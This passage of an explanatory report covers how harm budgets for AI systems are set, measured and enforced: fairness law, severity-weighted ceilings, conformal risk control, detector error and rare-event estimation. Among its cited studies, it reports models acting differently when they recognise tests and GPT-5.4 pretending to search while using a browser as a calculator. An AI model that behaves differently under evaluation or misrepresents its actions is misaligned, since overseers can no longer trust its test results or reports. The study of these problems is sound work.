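The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the standard but hasn't abolished it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement lower priority. *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* (Allen and Timko) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, stopped investigating complaints based only on disparate impact in September 2025. In an opinion dated June 9, 2026, the Justice Department called the Guidelines unconstitutional but acknowledged that they were "still in effect today".

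The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the agency aimed to issue a final rule in November and have it take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had sent the rescission to the White House for review, which is the last step made public. The Guidelines therefore appear to be still in force at the start of December 2026, though perhaps not for much longer. A separate plan to end the related record-keeping duties is at an earlier stage.

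Rescinding the Guidelines might leave employers with the same legal risk and less guidance on how to reduce it. Disparate-impact liability is in Title VII itself, which only Congress can amend, so rejected applicants could still sue. Other federal agencies could keep using the Guidelines. But employers would lose an officially approved method for showing that a test is related to the job, and according to National Law Review, it is an open question whether courts would continue to rely on that method.

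Several states have meanwhile strengthened their own laws. Allen and Timko list four:

| State | In force from | What the state did |
|---|---|---|
| California | October 2025 | Wrote disparate impact into its rules and adopted the Guidelines |
| New York | December 2025 | Wrote disparate impact into its human rights law |
| New Jersey | January 2026 | Wrote disparate impact into its rules and adopted the Guidelines |
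| Illinois | January 2026 | Banned AI in employment that has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one |

New Jersey differs most from the federal position. Someone who sues there can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative even if it works less well, whereas the Justice Department would require the alternative to work equally well. A company that hires across the country may therefore find it simplest to meet the strictest state's standard everywhere. In California, an employer can cite its own testing for bias in its defence, which gives it a reason to calculate these ratios before anyone sues.

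The Supreme Court may soon change how much weight courts give to group statistics. On October 19 it agreed to hear a case about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. Pupils at schools in richer areas need higher test scores to enter the admissions lottery (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). A group of parents argues that the county designed the policy to admit fewer Asian American children. Lower courts dismissed their lawsuit because Asian American pupils still won a larger share of places than their share of the applicants. Appeals courts elsewhere have disagreed about whether such a comparison should decide a case (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *US Law Week Feb. 2026 Circuit Split Review*).

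The Supreme Court (2026) is considering whether people who challenge an apparently neutral admissions policy must show that their racial group did worse overall relative to its share of applicants. The case concerns intentional discrimination by public schools, so it doesn't directly test the four-fifths rule. But the ruling could affect employment law too, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*. If the challengers win and courts apply the same reasoning to hiring, a good overall ratio would no longer protect an employer. An employer that lowered its cut-off score for some applicants to reach a ratio of 0.8 could face lawsuits from the people who lost out, even if their group still got more than its share of the jobs.

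## How is a budget for an AI system's harms built and enforced?

A fairness tolerance covers only one kind of harm. A lender whose AI system helps decide on loans might also refuse people who could repay, lend to people who can't, or show one customer another's finances. To write a failure budget, the lender has to list these harms, rank them by severity, choose a denominator for each harm's rate, and set a ceiling for each. It also has to put someone in charge of monitoring and decide what to do if the system exceeds a ceiling.

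### Listing the harms and the people they affect

One way to draw up the list is the Ethical Matrix, a method that the mathematician and auditor Cathy O'Neil uses to check algorithms. In *Dealing with High Impact AI*, a statement for a US Senate forum, O'Neil (2023) explains that the method starts from the question "For whom could this fail?" The auditor first defines a use case, meaning who uses the system, on whom, and for what decisions. The auditor then asks each group involved how the system could fail or help them, measures these concerns, and decides which are most urgent.

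Starting with the people affected can reveal harms that a general list of bad outputs would miss. O'Neil mentions a chatbot on an eating disorder charity's website that began giving diet and weight-loss advice, which would be unremarkable in a fitness app.

The table shows how the lender's list might begin (the entries are invented).

| Who is affected | Failure class | Unit of exposure |
|---|---|---|
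| Applicants who could repay | The system recommends refusing them | Applications from people who could repay |
| Borrowers who can't repay | The system recommends a loan anyway | Loans granted |
| Existing customers | The system shows their finances to someone else | Requests |
| A racial group | Its members pay more than similar borrowers | Loans granted, compared by group |

The unit for measuring harm depends on who is at risk. If a lender counted wrongful refusals per request, thousands of harmless questions about opening hours would make the rate look tiny.

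O'Neil also wants fairness limits stated in words that ordinary people can understand. In her hypothetical example for student loans, average interest rates must differ by less than one percentage point across race groups, after accounting for credit scores. An applicant could understand that limit and object, for example, that it ignores any part of the gap caused by credit scores that underrate one group.

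### A single budget with severity weights

In Bajaj's weighted budget, a critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. There are four ceilings:

| Use | Ceiling per 1,000 requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | 1 | Credit decisions, medical triage |
| Customer-facing | 5 | Customer service chatbot |
| Internal productivity | 20 | Searching company documents |
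| Experimental | 100 | Research prototypes |

The operator then calculates how much of the budget it has used:

budget used = (weighted failures ÷ thousands of requests) ÷ ceiling × 100%

Below 50%, the system's status is "healthy". From 50% to 80% it is "elevated", from 80% to 100% it is "warning", and above 100% it is "breached".

Bajaj's example contains a mistake. A credit system handles 100,000 requests in a month and has one critical and one high-severity failure, which count as 5 weighted failures. That is 5 ÷ 100 = 0.05 per 1,000 requests, or 5% of a ceiling of 1, so the system is healthy by the formula. The paper's table lists 50% and a status of "warning", but even 50% would only make the system "elevated". The 50% is probably a slip, because the table's figure for a customer chatbot, 0.16%, matches the formula.

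The ceiling is loose. The lender's monthly budget of 100 points allows 33 critical failures, such as ruinous credit decisions.

Because six low-severity failures equal one critical failure, the weights also let an operator offset serious failures by fixing trivial ones. If the lender corrects a fault that put spelling mistakes in 60 letters a month, it frees 30 points, enough for 10 more critical failures. Raising the critical weight to 100 would make one critical failure equal 200 spelling mistakes, but only a separate ceiling for critical failures would rule out this offsetting.

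The formula also needs a fixed time window. It counts failures and requests up to the present, and although the example covers a month, the formula doesn't require that. Over a year of 1.2 million requests, the lender would have 1,200 points. If it had no failures in the first eleven months, it could have 400 critical failures in December without a breach.

Bajaj describes the ceiling of 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%, as consistent with regulation, but the references don't support this. Bajaj cites the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act for the "Basel" rules on banks' models, but that law covers the security of financial firms' networks and information systems, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. Bajaj also cites a review of AI, numbered TR24/1, for a threshold of customer harm from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's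 financial regulator. TR24/1 is actually the FCA's *Retirement income advice thematic review* (2024). The EU's AI Act, which Bajaj cites too, gives no number for acceptable risk. The 0.1% is therefore best treated as Bajaj's own judgement. A system with only critical failures would reach the ceiling at a failure rate of 0.033%, so the ceiling isn't quite a 0.1% failure rate.

### Separate ceilings for severe harms

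RADE, the framework by Abbas and colleagues, keeps severe harms out of the total. Its name stands for "risk-adjusted deployment efficiency". It compares whole systems, including their safety checks and human reviewers, rather than just the models inside them. The operator chooses the system with the highest value of:

RADE = U − λ × (C_infer + C_retry + C_review + Σ pₖLₖ)

but may only consider systems that satisfy:

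pₖ ≤ εₖ for every critical failure class k

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| U | Average value per request, counting only requests that end in a correct result |
| λ | The rate that converts costs into units of value (1 if both are in money) |
| C_infer, C_retry, C_review | Average cost per request of running the system, trying again and human review |
| pₖ | Probability per request of a failure in class k |
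| Lₖ | Damage done by one failure in class k |
| Σ pₖLₖ | Expected damage per request, added up over the failure classes that have a defensible price |
| εₖ | Ceiling on the probability of a failure in class k |

A system must also stay within limits on delay, computing resources and exposure of private data. All the limits depend on where the operator deploys the system, so the same model could be acceptable in a library but not in a hospital.

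Severe failures appear only in the ceilings, partly because adding a severity score to a sum of money gives a number with no meaningful unit. Abbas and colleagues also have the ethical reason that some harms should not be for sale.

In a hypothetical example, a company is choosing between two versions of a customer service assistant and allows at most 1 leak of sensitive data per million requests.

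| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Value minus costs, before leaks | $0.70 per request | $0.63 per request |
| Leaks per million requests | 3 | 0.5 |

Version A is over the ceiling, so the company must choose version B, even if version A earned ten times as much. The ceiling on a severe harm is a side constraint, a limit that holds whatever the operator would gain by breaking it. If the company put a price on leaks instead, version A would be the better choice unless each leak cost more than $28,000 (the $0.07 difference in value divided by 2.5 extra leaks per million).

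Abbas and colleagues classify a harm as severe by default if it falls on people who did not accept the risk, or if any price for it would rest on assumptions. A wrongful fraud flag would usually qualify on both grounds. For harms with a price, Lₖ must cover the losses of everyone affected, because otherwise a system could look efficient when its victims are cheap to compensate.

RADE gives the operator no reason to reduce a severe harm once it is below the ceiling. Systems with 0.9 and 0.1 leaks per million both pass, and the operator would choose the worse one if it earned slightly more. British safety law would require the operator to make the improvement unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. An operator could add that duty to RADE. It could also keep severity weights for minor failures, where trading one for another does little damage. Abbas and colleagues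 present RADE as a concept and have not tested it on a live system. RADE also lacks a time window and a rule for what to do if a system exceeds a ceiling after launch.

### Why each group needs its own ceiling

Suppose a system handles 500,000 requests and its ceiling for severe failures is 0.01%. A small group of users, such as speakers of a minority language, sends 2% of the requests.

| | Requests | Failure rate | Expected failures |
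|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Everyone else | 490,000 | 0.005% | 24.5 |
| Total | 500,000 | 0.0069% | 34.5 |

The system passes, because the ceiling allows 50 failures. But the small group's failure rate is ten times the ceiling and twenty times everyone else's rate. It could get much worse before the average showed a problem. If w is the group's share of requests, the average stays within the ceiling as long as:

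group's rate ≤ [ceiling − (1 − w) × everyone else's rate] ÷ w

Here that comes to 0.255%, more than 25 times the ceiling. The smaller the group, the higher its failure rate can be. Improving the system for the majority would even allow more failures in the minority.

As the first section explained, Abbas and colleagues require every ceiling to hold within each affected group. That would limit the small group to one expected failure in its 10,000 requests, although with so few failures it is hard to tell a breach from bad luck. They add that the ceilings for severe harms must apply equally to requests that earn the operator little. A system designed to maximise profit will spend more on its valuable customers, which may be fair if they get faster responses but not if they get safer ones.

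Averages can also hide danger within a single action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that act through software tools, for example by sending an email or a payment. Text from an untrusted website might reasonably influence the wording of an email, but it should never determine who receives it. A test that scores the whole action can miss a wrong recipient among many harmless details. Rahman and colleagues therefore give each type of detail its own risk budget. In tests with six language models, their method kept to these budgets more consistently than the alternatives they tried.

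### Tuning a system to its ceiling

An operator whose system exceeds its ceiling can improve the model or let it act on fewer cases. When the system is unsure, it can decline to answer, which researchers call abstaining, or pass the case to a person. If the system acts on a score, the operator can also change the threshold at which it acts.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a formula for the least a system must abstain. If it fails on a share μ of all cases and the ceiling is α, then:

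share of cases it must decline ≥ (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

Suppose a system gets 240 of every 1,000 cases wrong and the ceiling is 10% of the cases it answers. Even if it could identify its own mistakes perfectly, it would have to decline 156 cases. It would then get 84 of the remaining 844 wrong, which is just under 10%. Kotte found a 24% failure rate for a large open model that found names in text, and 42% for a much smaller one. Under the same assumptions, the smaller model would have to decline at least 35.6% of its cases.

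Real systems have to decline more than this, because they are bad at recognising their mistakes. The models that Kotte tested reported average confidence of 74% to 97%, while their failure rates ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the task. Checking whether a model gave the same answer when asked several times was usually a better guide to its mistakes than its reported confidence.

Someone still has to deal with the declined cases. If the lender's system declined 156 of every 1,000 requests, staff would have 15,600 cases to review each month. At five minutes each, that is 1,300 hours, or about eight full-time jobs. Abbas and colleagues warn that reviewers tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, so the lender should count the reviewers' mistakes towards the ceiling as well. If the system refuses to answer and no staff member takes over, the user has to finish the work.

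Moving the operating threshold has a different drawback, because the system then makes more of the opposite error. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, measured this for a program that searches logged chatbot conversations for harmful content. When they set the threshold to flag at most 5% of safe items, the program caught 93.2% of harmful replies from the chatbot, but only 78.6% of harmful requests from users and 61.1% of those about chemical weapons.

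A model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how it will perform under such a limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, scored 88.5% on a standard measure of accuracy for requests, almost the same as Iris Content Guard's 88.8%. But with the 5% limit, DeepSeek caught only 46.6% of harmful requests. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, so a stricter threshold discards many real violations along with the false alarms. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to choose thresholds using a labelled sample of their own conversations, because the false-alarm rate may differ from the rate in the researchers' own tests.

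### Conformal risk control

A threshold that kept failures under the ceiling last month may not do so next month. Conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing a threshold that keeps the expected loss on the next case below a ceiling. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced it. The operator collects n past cases whose correct results it knows, and works out how much loss the system would have caused at each possible threshold. It then picks the least cautious threshold for which:

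(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ + B) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

Lᵢ is the loss on past case i, B is the largest loss that one case can cause, and α is the ceiling. If a harmful result counts as 1 and anything else as 0, then B is 1. With 999 past cases and a ceiling of 1%, the lender can accept a threshold that would have caused up to 9 harmful results, since (9 + 1) ÷ 1,000 = 1%.

The extra B is the next case's loss, assumed to be as large as possible. If the next case is like the past ones, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 cases in the combined set, so its expected loss is the average loss over the set. The formula keeps that average at or below 1%.

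Strict ceilings require many past cases. With 99 cases and a ceiling of 1%, the lender could not accept a single harmful result. With fewer cases, no threshold would satisfy the formula, and the method would default to the most cautious setting, such as sending every case to staff. A ceiling of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 past cases without a failure, almost as many as the 10,000 total requests from the small group in the earlier example.

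The guarantee also applies only on average over many possible sets of past cases, so a particular set may lead to a threshold that is too loose. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical images of growths in the gut, with a ceiling of 10% on the share of each growth that the software missed. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87%, but the results typically varied by about 1.1 percentage points, so many must have been above 10%. A lender that wants to be fairly sure of staying below 10% should use a stricter version of the method or set a lower target.

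The choice of denominator can make a budget misleading. *CORA* (2026), a method for AI agents that operate mobile phone apps, scores the risk of each proposed action and blocks those above a threshold, which it sets using conformal risk control. The paper states that with a budget of 1%, no more than 1% of the agent's autonomous actions will be harmful on average. But its formula divides by all the actions the agent proposes, including blocked ones. If the agent proposes 10,000 actions and carries out half of them, the formula allows 100 harmful actions among the 5,000 carried out, which is 2%.

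Limiting the rate of harm among the actions carried out is harder, because the original method works only if a more cautious threshold never increases the loss. Here it can, since blocking a harmless action raises the share of harmful ones among those that remain. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to such cases. The guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how much adding or removing one past case shifts the chosen threshold. The paper also applies the extended method to predictions of reoffending, to reduce bias across overlapping groups of race and sex. Overlapping groups matter because a system can meet its ceiling for women and for Black people while failing Black women far more often.

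The most fragile assumption is that future cases resemble past ones. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. Kotte tested related methods on 716 combinations of model, task, confidence score and ceiling. The best method gave a guarantee for only 80, mostly because the models failed too often. All 80 guarantees held in the main test, where the new cases came from the same source as the old ones. But when Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, failures exceeded the ceiling in 14 of 16 tests.

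Those 16 tests were severe, since the models failed on at least 40% of the new cases and the ceiling was 10%. In a milder test, in which the data came in order, a fixed threshold exceeded the ceiling in 15 of 25 cases. Updating the threshold after each result cut that to 1 in 25, but it did not prevent the 14 failures in the severe tests. Another method had no violations in the 16 severe tests, because it declined to answer whenever it could not guarantee the result. However, this method needs the correct answer even for cases it declined. A lender usually can't provide that, because it never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid.

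Past data often predict ethical harms poorly. For example, a new benefit rule changes which honest claims look suspicious, and a chatbot may suddenly become popular with teenagers. An operator should therefore recalculate its thresholds after any such change and treat the old guarantee as void until then.

### What happens on a breach

O'Neil compares monitoring an AI system to flying a plane, which needs cockpit instruments even after engineers have tested it at the factory. Each important class of failure gets a dial, with a red line at its ceiling. The comparison also implies a pilot, someone with the authority to act when a needle crosses the line. Bajaj's status bands provide the dials but don't specify a response, so a "breached" system could keep running.

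In *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, Catapang (2026) proposes "gates" with numerical triggers that a system must pass at each stage of development and use. The result determines whether the operator releases the new version, refers the problem to someone more senior or goes back to an earlier version. One suggested trigger is a gap of more than 0.1 between groups. In Catapang's example, a customer support chatbot recommends refunds in 65% of cases for one group and 55% for another, so the gap is exactly at the limit. Rates of 12% and 3% would not set off the trigger, although the chatbot would be recommending refunds four times as often for one group.

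Catapang has not yet tested the framework and wants anyone who does to fix the thresholds before seeing the results. An operator should do the same with its budget. Otherwise, a team that finds 12 failures against a ceiling of 10 may find reasons to raise the ceiling to 15.

Going back to an earlier version helps only if that version was within the budget. Updates can also change a system's behaviour without anyone noticing. Abbas and colleagues suggest running the old and new versions on the same requests and measuring how often they choose different outcomes, such as answering or referring the case to a person. If the lender's new version handles 3% of requests differently, staff can inspect those before release. This check would miss an answer that changed from right to wrong, so the lender would also need to test accuracy.

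A breach rule for the lender's wrongful refusals might look like this (the steps are invented, with Bajaj's percentages):

| Budget used | What the lender does |
|---|---|
| 50% | A named manager reviews every failure so far |
| 80% | Staff check every refusal before it goes out |
| Over 100% | Staff take over all decisions, and the lender reopens recent refusals |

The lender would need a stricter rule for leaks of customers' financial data, where a single case might justify switching the system off. It should also decide in advance the conditions for switching it back on, such as finding the cause and passing a new test for every group. Otherwise, managers under pressure could restart the system as soon as the four weeks ended and the count returned to zero.

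The hardest part of the rule to follow may be having staff take over from the software. If the lender has cut its loan officers from 50 to 5 because the software does their work, it can't switch the software off without leaving applicants waiting for months. The officers may also make more mistakes than the software did, so switching it off could increase wrongful refusals. The lender therefore needs to measure its staff's error rate before it writes the rule, and to keep enough trained people to take over.

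## How can anyone tell whether a budget has been kept?

A breach rule works only if people can tell when a breach has happened. Suppose the lender's staff check 1,000 of the AI system's answers and find no leaks of customers' data. The system may never leak data, but if it did so in one of every 2,000 answers on average, a sample of 1,000 would still contain no leaks about 61% of the time.

### How many clean cases a ceiling needs

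If a system fails at a rate p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean sample, statisticians usually look for the rate that would produce such luck only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

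p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The lender's 1,000 clean answers show only that the leak rate is probably below 0.3%.

| Ceiling | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |

At two minutes per case, reviewing 3,000 cases takes 100 hours, and reviewing 300,000 takes 10,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work. If the sample contains one failure, the number of cases needed for a 0.1% ceiling rises from 3,000 to about 4,700.

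Even a system that fails at half the 0.1% ceiling has only a 22% chance of passing this test by getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. But a few failures don't prove a breach, because a system exactly at the ceiling would average three in 3,000 cases. The lender would need to see at least seven to be fairly sure that the true rate was above the ceiling. One to six failures would be inconclusive, so whoever sets a budget should decide in advance who has the burden of proof. It seems reasonable to make the operator prove that the rate of financial data leaks is below the ceiling, whereas a system that makes spelling mistakes could keep running until someone proves that it makes too many.

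Each group with its own ceiling needs its own sample. If speakers of a minority language send 2% of requests, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 60 of theirs, and 60 cases without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 5%. The operator would have to draw about 150,000 requests at random to get 3,000 from that group. Sampling the group separately would take far fewer requests, but the operator must know who belongs to it, and about 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had not given their race.

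The rule of three also assumes that the cases are independent. Three thousand messages from 50 users provide much less evidence than one message each from 3,000 users, because a fault that affects one person's conversation may affect every message in it.

### Why automated detectors miscount rare harms

Most operators can't pay people to read 300,000 conversations, so they use software to look for harmful ones. Suppose 1% of 10,000 conversations are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones.

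| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 15% of the flags are correct. An operator that counted every flag as a harm would report a rate of 5.85%, almost six times the true rate. If staff checked the flags and kept only the real cases, they would report 0.9% and miss ten harmful conversations.

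The operator can correct the count without checking every flag if it knows how often the detector makes each kind of mistake:

true rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (share of harm caught − false positive rate)

Here that is (5.85% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 1%. But the answer is very sensitive to the false positive rate. An operator that put this rate at 4.5% instead of 5% would calculate 1.6%, and one that put it at 5.5% would calculate 0.4%. With an error of half a percentage point, the calculation can't show whether a ceiling of 0.1% has been kept.

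The same problem appeared in an October 2026 test of Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for platforms with young users (Tuzhykov, 2026, *SITO*). The test used 2,332 invented messages, about half of them harmful, in six categories such as bullying and romance scams. On English text, the service caught 85–94% of the harmful messages, depending on the category, and wrongly flagged at most 4.3% of the harmless ones. But if 1% of a platform's messages were harmful, only 18–36% of flags in three of the categories would be correct.

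The service made no false flags in the other three categories, but each had fewer than 120 harmless English messages. Tuzhykov calculates that the actual false positive rate could be as high as 3.2%, in which case only about one flag in five would be correct.

False flags were more common in messages originally written in Ukrainian (4.3%) than in those originally written in English (1.3%). The plausible ranges overlap (2.1–8.7% for Ukrainian and 0.7–2.4% for English), so the gap may be due to chance. It may also come from the test itself. All seven false flags on original Ukrainian text were on harmless messages made by removing the harmful part of a harmful message, and Ukrainian translations of English messages had a false-flag rate of 0.8%. A platform with a 3% ceiling on false flags in each language couldn't tell from this test whether it had kept to the ceiling in Ukrainian.

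The service caught 95% of harmful messages from perpetrators but only 64% of bystanders' reports of harm to someone else, although Tuzhykov did not use the service's settings for such reports. An operator that relied on these flags would undercount harms that are reported mostly by bystanders.

The service could do better or worse on real messages. The harmless test messages closely resembled harmful ones, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false flags. But language models wrote all the test messages, and the service caught only 19 of 28 harmful ones from a model that had written few of them. The vendor hired the company that funded the study, but it had no editorial control.

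### When experts disagree about what counts

Human reviewers don't fully solve the problem, because they may disagree about which replies are failures. The clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. Suppose two clinicians grade the same 1,000 replies, agree on 740, and each mark 200 as bad. They both mark 70 replies as bad and disagree about another 260. The failure rate is 7% if both must object and 33% if one objection is enough. Whether the operator has kept to a 20% ceiling therefore depends on which rule applies, and the operator may never have written that rule down.

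Percentage agreement can also overstate how consistent reviewers are. Two people who each marked 15% of replies as bad at random would agree about 75% of the time, mostly on replies that neither had marked. OpenAI describes the clinicians' consistency as "fair", but its announcement doesn't give a figure corrected for chance.

An operator can reduce the disagreement by defining the failure class more narrowly. Clinicians would probably agree more often on whether a reply named a method of suicide than on whether it was supportive enough. But a chatbot can do a lot of harm without naming a method, and a narrow definition may miss much of it. If the operator keeps the broad definition, it should decide in advance who grades the replies and how to settle disagreements, for example by asking a third clinician.

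### Why test scores and old estimates mislead

Tests made up of deliberately difficult conversations, such as OpenAI's on suicide and self-harm, don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. If 1 in 1,000 real conversations is that difficult, and a model fails in 10% of the difficult ones and none of the others, its real failure rate is 0.01%. If difficult conversations were ten times as common, the same model would have the same test score but a real failure rate of 0.1%.

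Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked a model to judge whether conversations came from tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from each kind of standard test as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI therefore tried a more realistic method. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply, and had the new model write another. An automated grader then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. They compared the results with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations in all. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time.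 Tests using difficult prompts did so 54% of the time on the same categories.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its predicted rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, but some were much further off. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases. The actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system. Across all 20 behaviours, the method was no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model.

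This method is accurate enough to warn an operator that a new model will probably be far over its ceiling, but not to show that the model will be just under it. OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

Outsiders can run a rougher version of the same check. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private data with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023–2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. WildChat's conversations are with earlier ChatGPT models, so it may work less well for other companies' products.

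Even a good estimate goes out of date. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical bad behaviour varied more while one model was in use than it changed when the next model replaced it, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during that time. OpenAI warned that its figures on users in distress could change as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour changed.

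The detector can change as well. Tuteliq released new versions almost daily during Tuzhykov's study. One update changed only the software around the model. Tuzhykov sent the same 443 messages in the same way before and after that update, and the share of harmful messages the detector caught rose from 90% to 97%. An operator that measured harm by counting flags would have seen an apparent increase that came only from the detector.

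After an update, the count of clean cases has to start again. If the lender's staff can review 500 answers a week and the vendor updates the system every two weeks, they can review at most 1,000 answers from each version. The lender therefore can't confirm a ceiling below 0.3% unless it can show that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

### Failures that nobody reports

Many operators learn about failures from alarms and complaints, but some failures trigger neither. Monitoring that only checks for downtime misses false answers. Bajaj collected 36 AI incidents from public sources such as court documents, regulators' files and news reports. In 19 of them (53%), no monitoring alarm went off, and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

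The 53% is a weak guide to AI failures in general. The sample is small and contains only incidents serious enough to become public. Bajaj alone decided whether each was silent. A second person labelled 20 of the incidents, but only by type of failure. Five of the 19 silent incidents were faults in the evaluation system itself, which Bajaj counts as silent by definition. Without that category, the share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%. The true share could be lower still, because problems that operators catch within minutes seldom end up in court, or higher, because failures that nobody discovers can't be in the sample.

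Some harms leave no evidence to find. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) gives the example of privacy. Someone whose data is exposed may suffer no visible injury or financial loss, but may fear future misuse or avoid doing things that others could monitor.

Wrongly rejected job applicants also have little reason to complain, since they may never suspect a mistake. Suppose an employer's software rejects 10,000 people and three of them complain. Counting complaints gives a failure rate of 0.03%. The employer then asks recruiters to re-examine a random sample of 300 rejected applications, and they find that 15 of them, or 5%, should have gone through. At that rate, about 500 of the 10,000 people were wrongly rejected, though with a sample of 300 the true number could plausibly be from 300 to 800.

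The recruiters may also miss the same things as the software, particularly if it learned from their past decisions. A stronger check is to let a small random sample of rejected applicants through and see how they do in interviews or on the job. A lender could do the same by approving a few loans that its system would refuse. It would lose money on some of them but learn how many of the people it normally turns away would have repaid.

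### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Researchers have recently developed ways to estimate very rare outputs without millions of trials. One approach is importance sampling, in which researchers make a less safe copy of a model, collect harmful answers from it, and then correct for how much more likely the copy was to give them. The version used by Angell and colleagues is:

estimated rate = (1 ÷ k) × Σ h(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x)

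Here k is the number of answers sampled from the unsafe copy. For each answer x, h(x) is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, p(x) is the original model's probability of giving it, and q(x) is the copy's. Suppose 50 of 500 answers are harmful, and the copy was 1,000 times as likely as the original to give each of them. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of about that size from 500 samples. Their results generally matched those of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times as many answers. But each estimate applies to one exact wording of a request, and small changes in wording can change the rate greatly. When asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer about once in 8 million tries, they estimated. For the worst of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 28%. The method also requires the model's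 weights, which most operators that rent a model don't have, and it relies on an automated judge that can make mistakes.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the rates of much rarer events, down to one in a billion. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion trials to measure such a rate to within 10%. Their method trains the altered copy to produce the event more often while keeping it close to the original. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true rate. Most of the events were simple, such as whether a certain word appeared, because the researchers needed cases where they could calculate the true rate. Nobody can yet calculate the true rate of replies that encourage self-harm.

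Another approach is to extrapolate from the riskiest requests in a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest risk in a set of requests grows in a regular way as the set gets larger. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests draws a harmful answer once in 10⁶ tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 once in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 should draw a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60.

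When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Like conformal risk control, the method relies on later requests resembling the test ones, so its forecasts could be far too low if users find new ways to get around the safeguards.

Operators that can only send a model prompts and read its replies have fewer options. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those that draw the most extreme replies, create variations of them, and repeat. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three rounds, the estimated probability of a reply that extreme is 1 in 1,000. The method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 prompts, but the researchers tested those two models only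 for excessively long replies. They also warn that the results do not estimate what happens in real use, because software generated the prompts.

With errors this large, an operator needs a wide margin. If its ceiling is 1 in 100,000 and its estimate could be too low by a factor of 16, the estimate must be below 1 in 1.6 million for the operator to be confident that it is within budget.

### Meeting the number without reducing harm

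Difficulties in measurement also give operators ways to stay within a budget on paper. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and warn that the EU's AI Act invites it, because companies assess many of their own risks. Suppose the benefits agency has a ceiling of 1 wrongful flag per 1,000 claims. In four weeks its software examines 100,000 claims and wrongly flags 400 honest people. The agency could report any of these figures:

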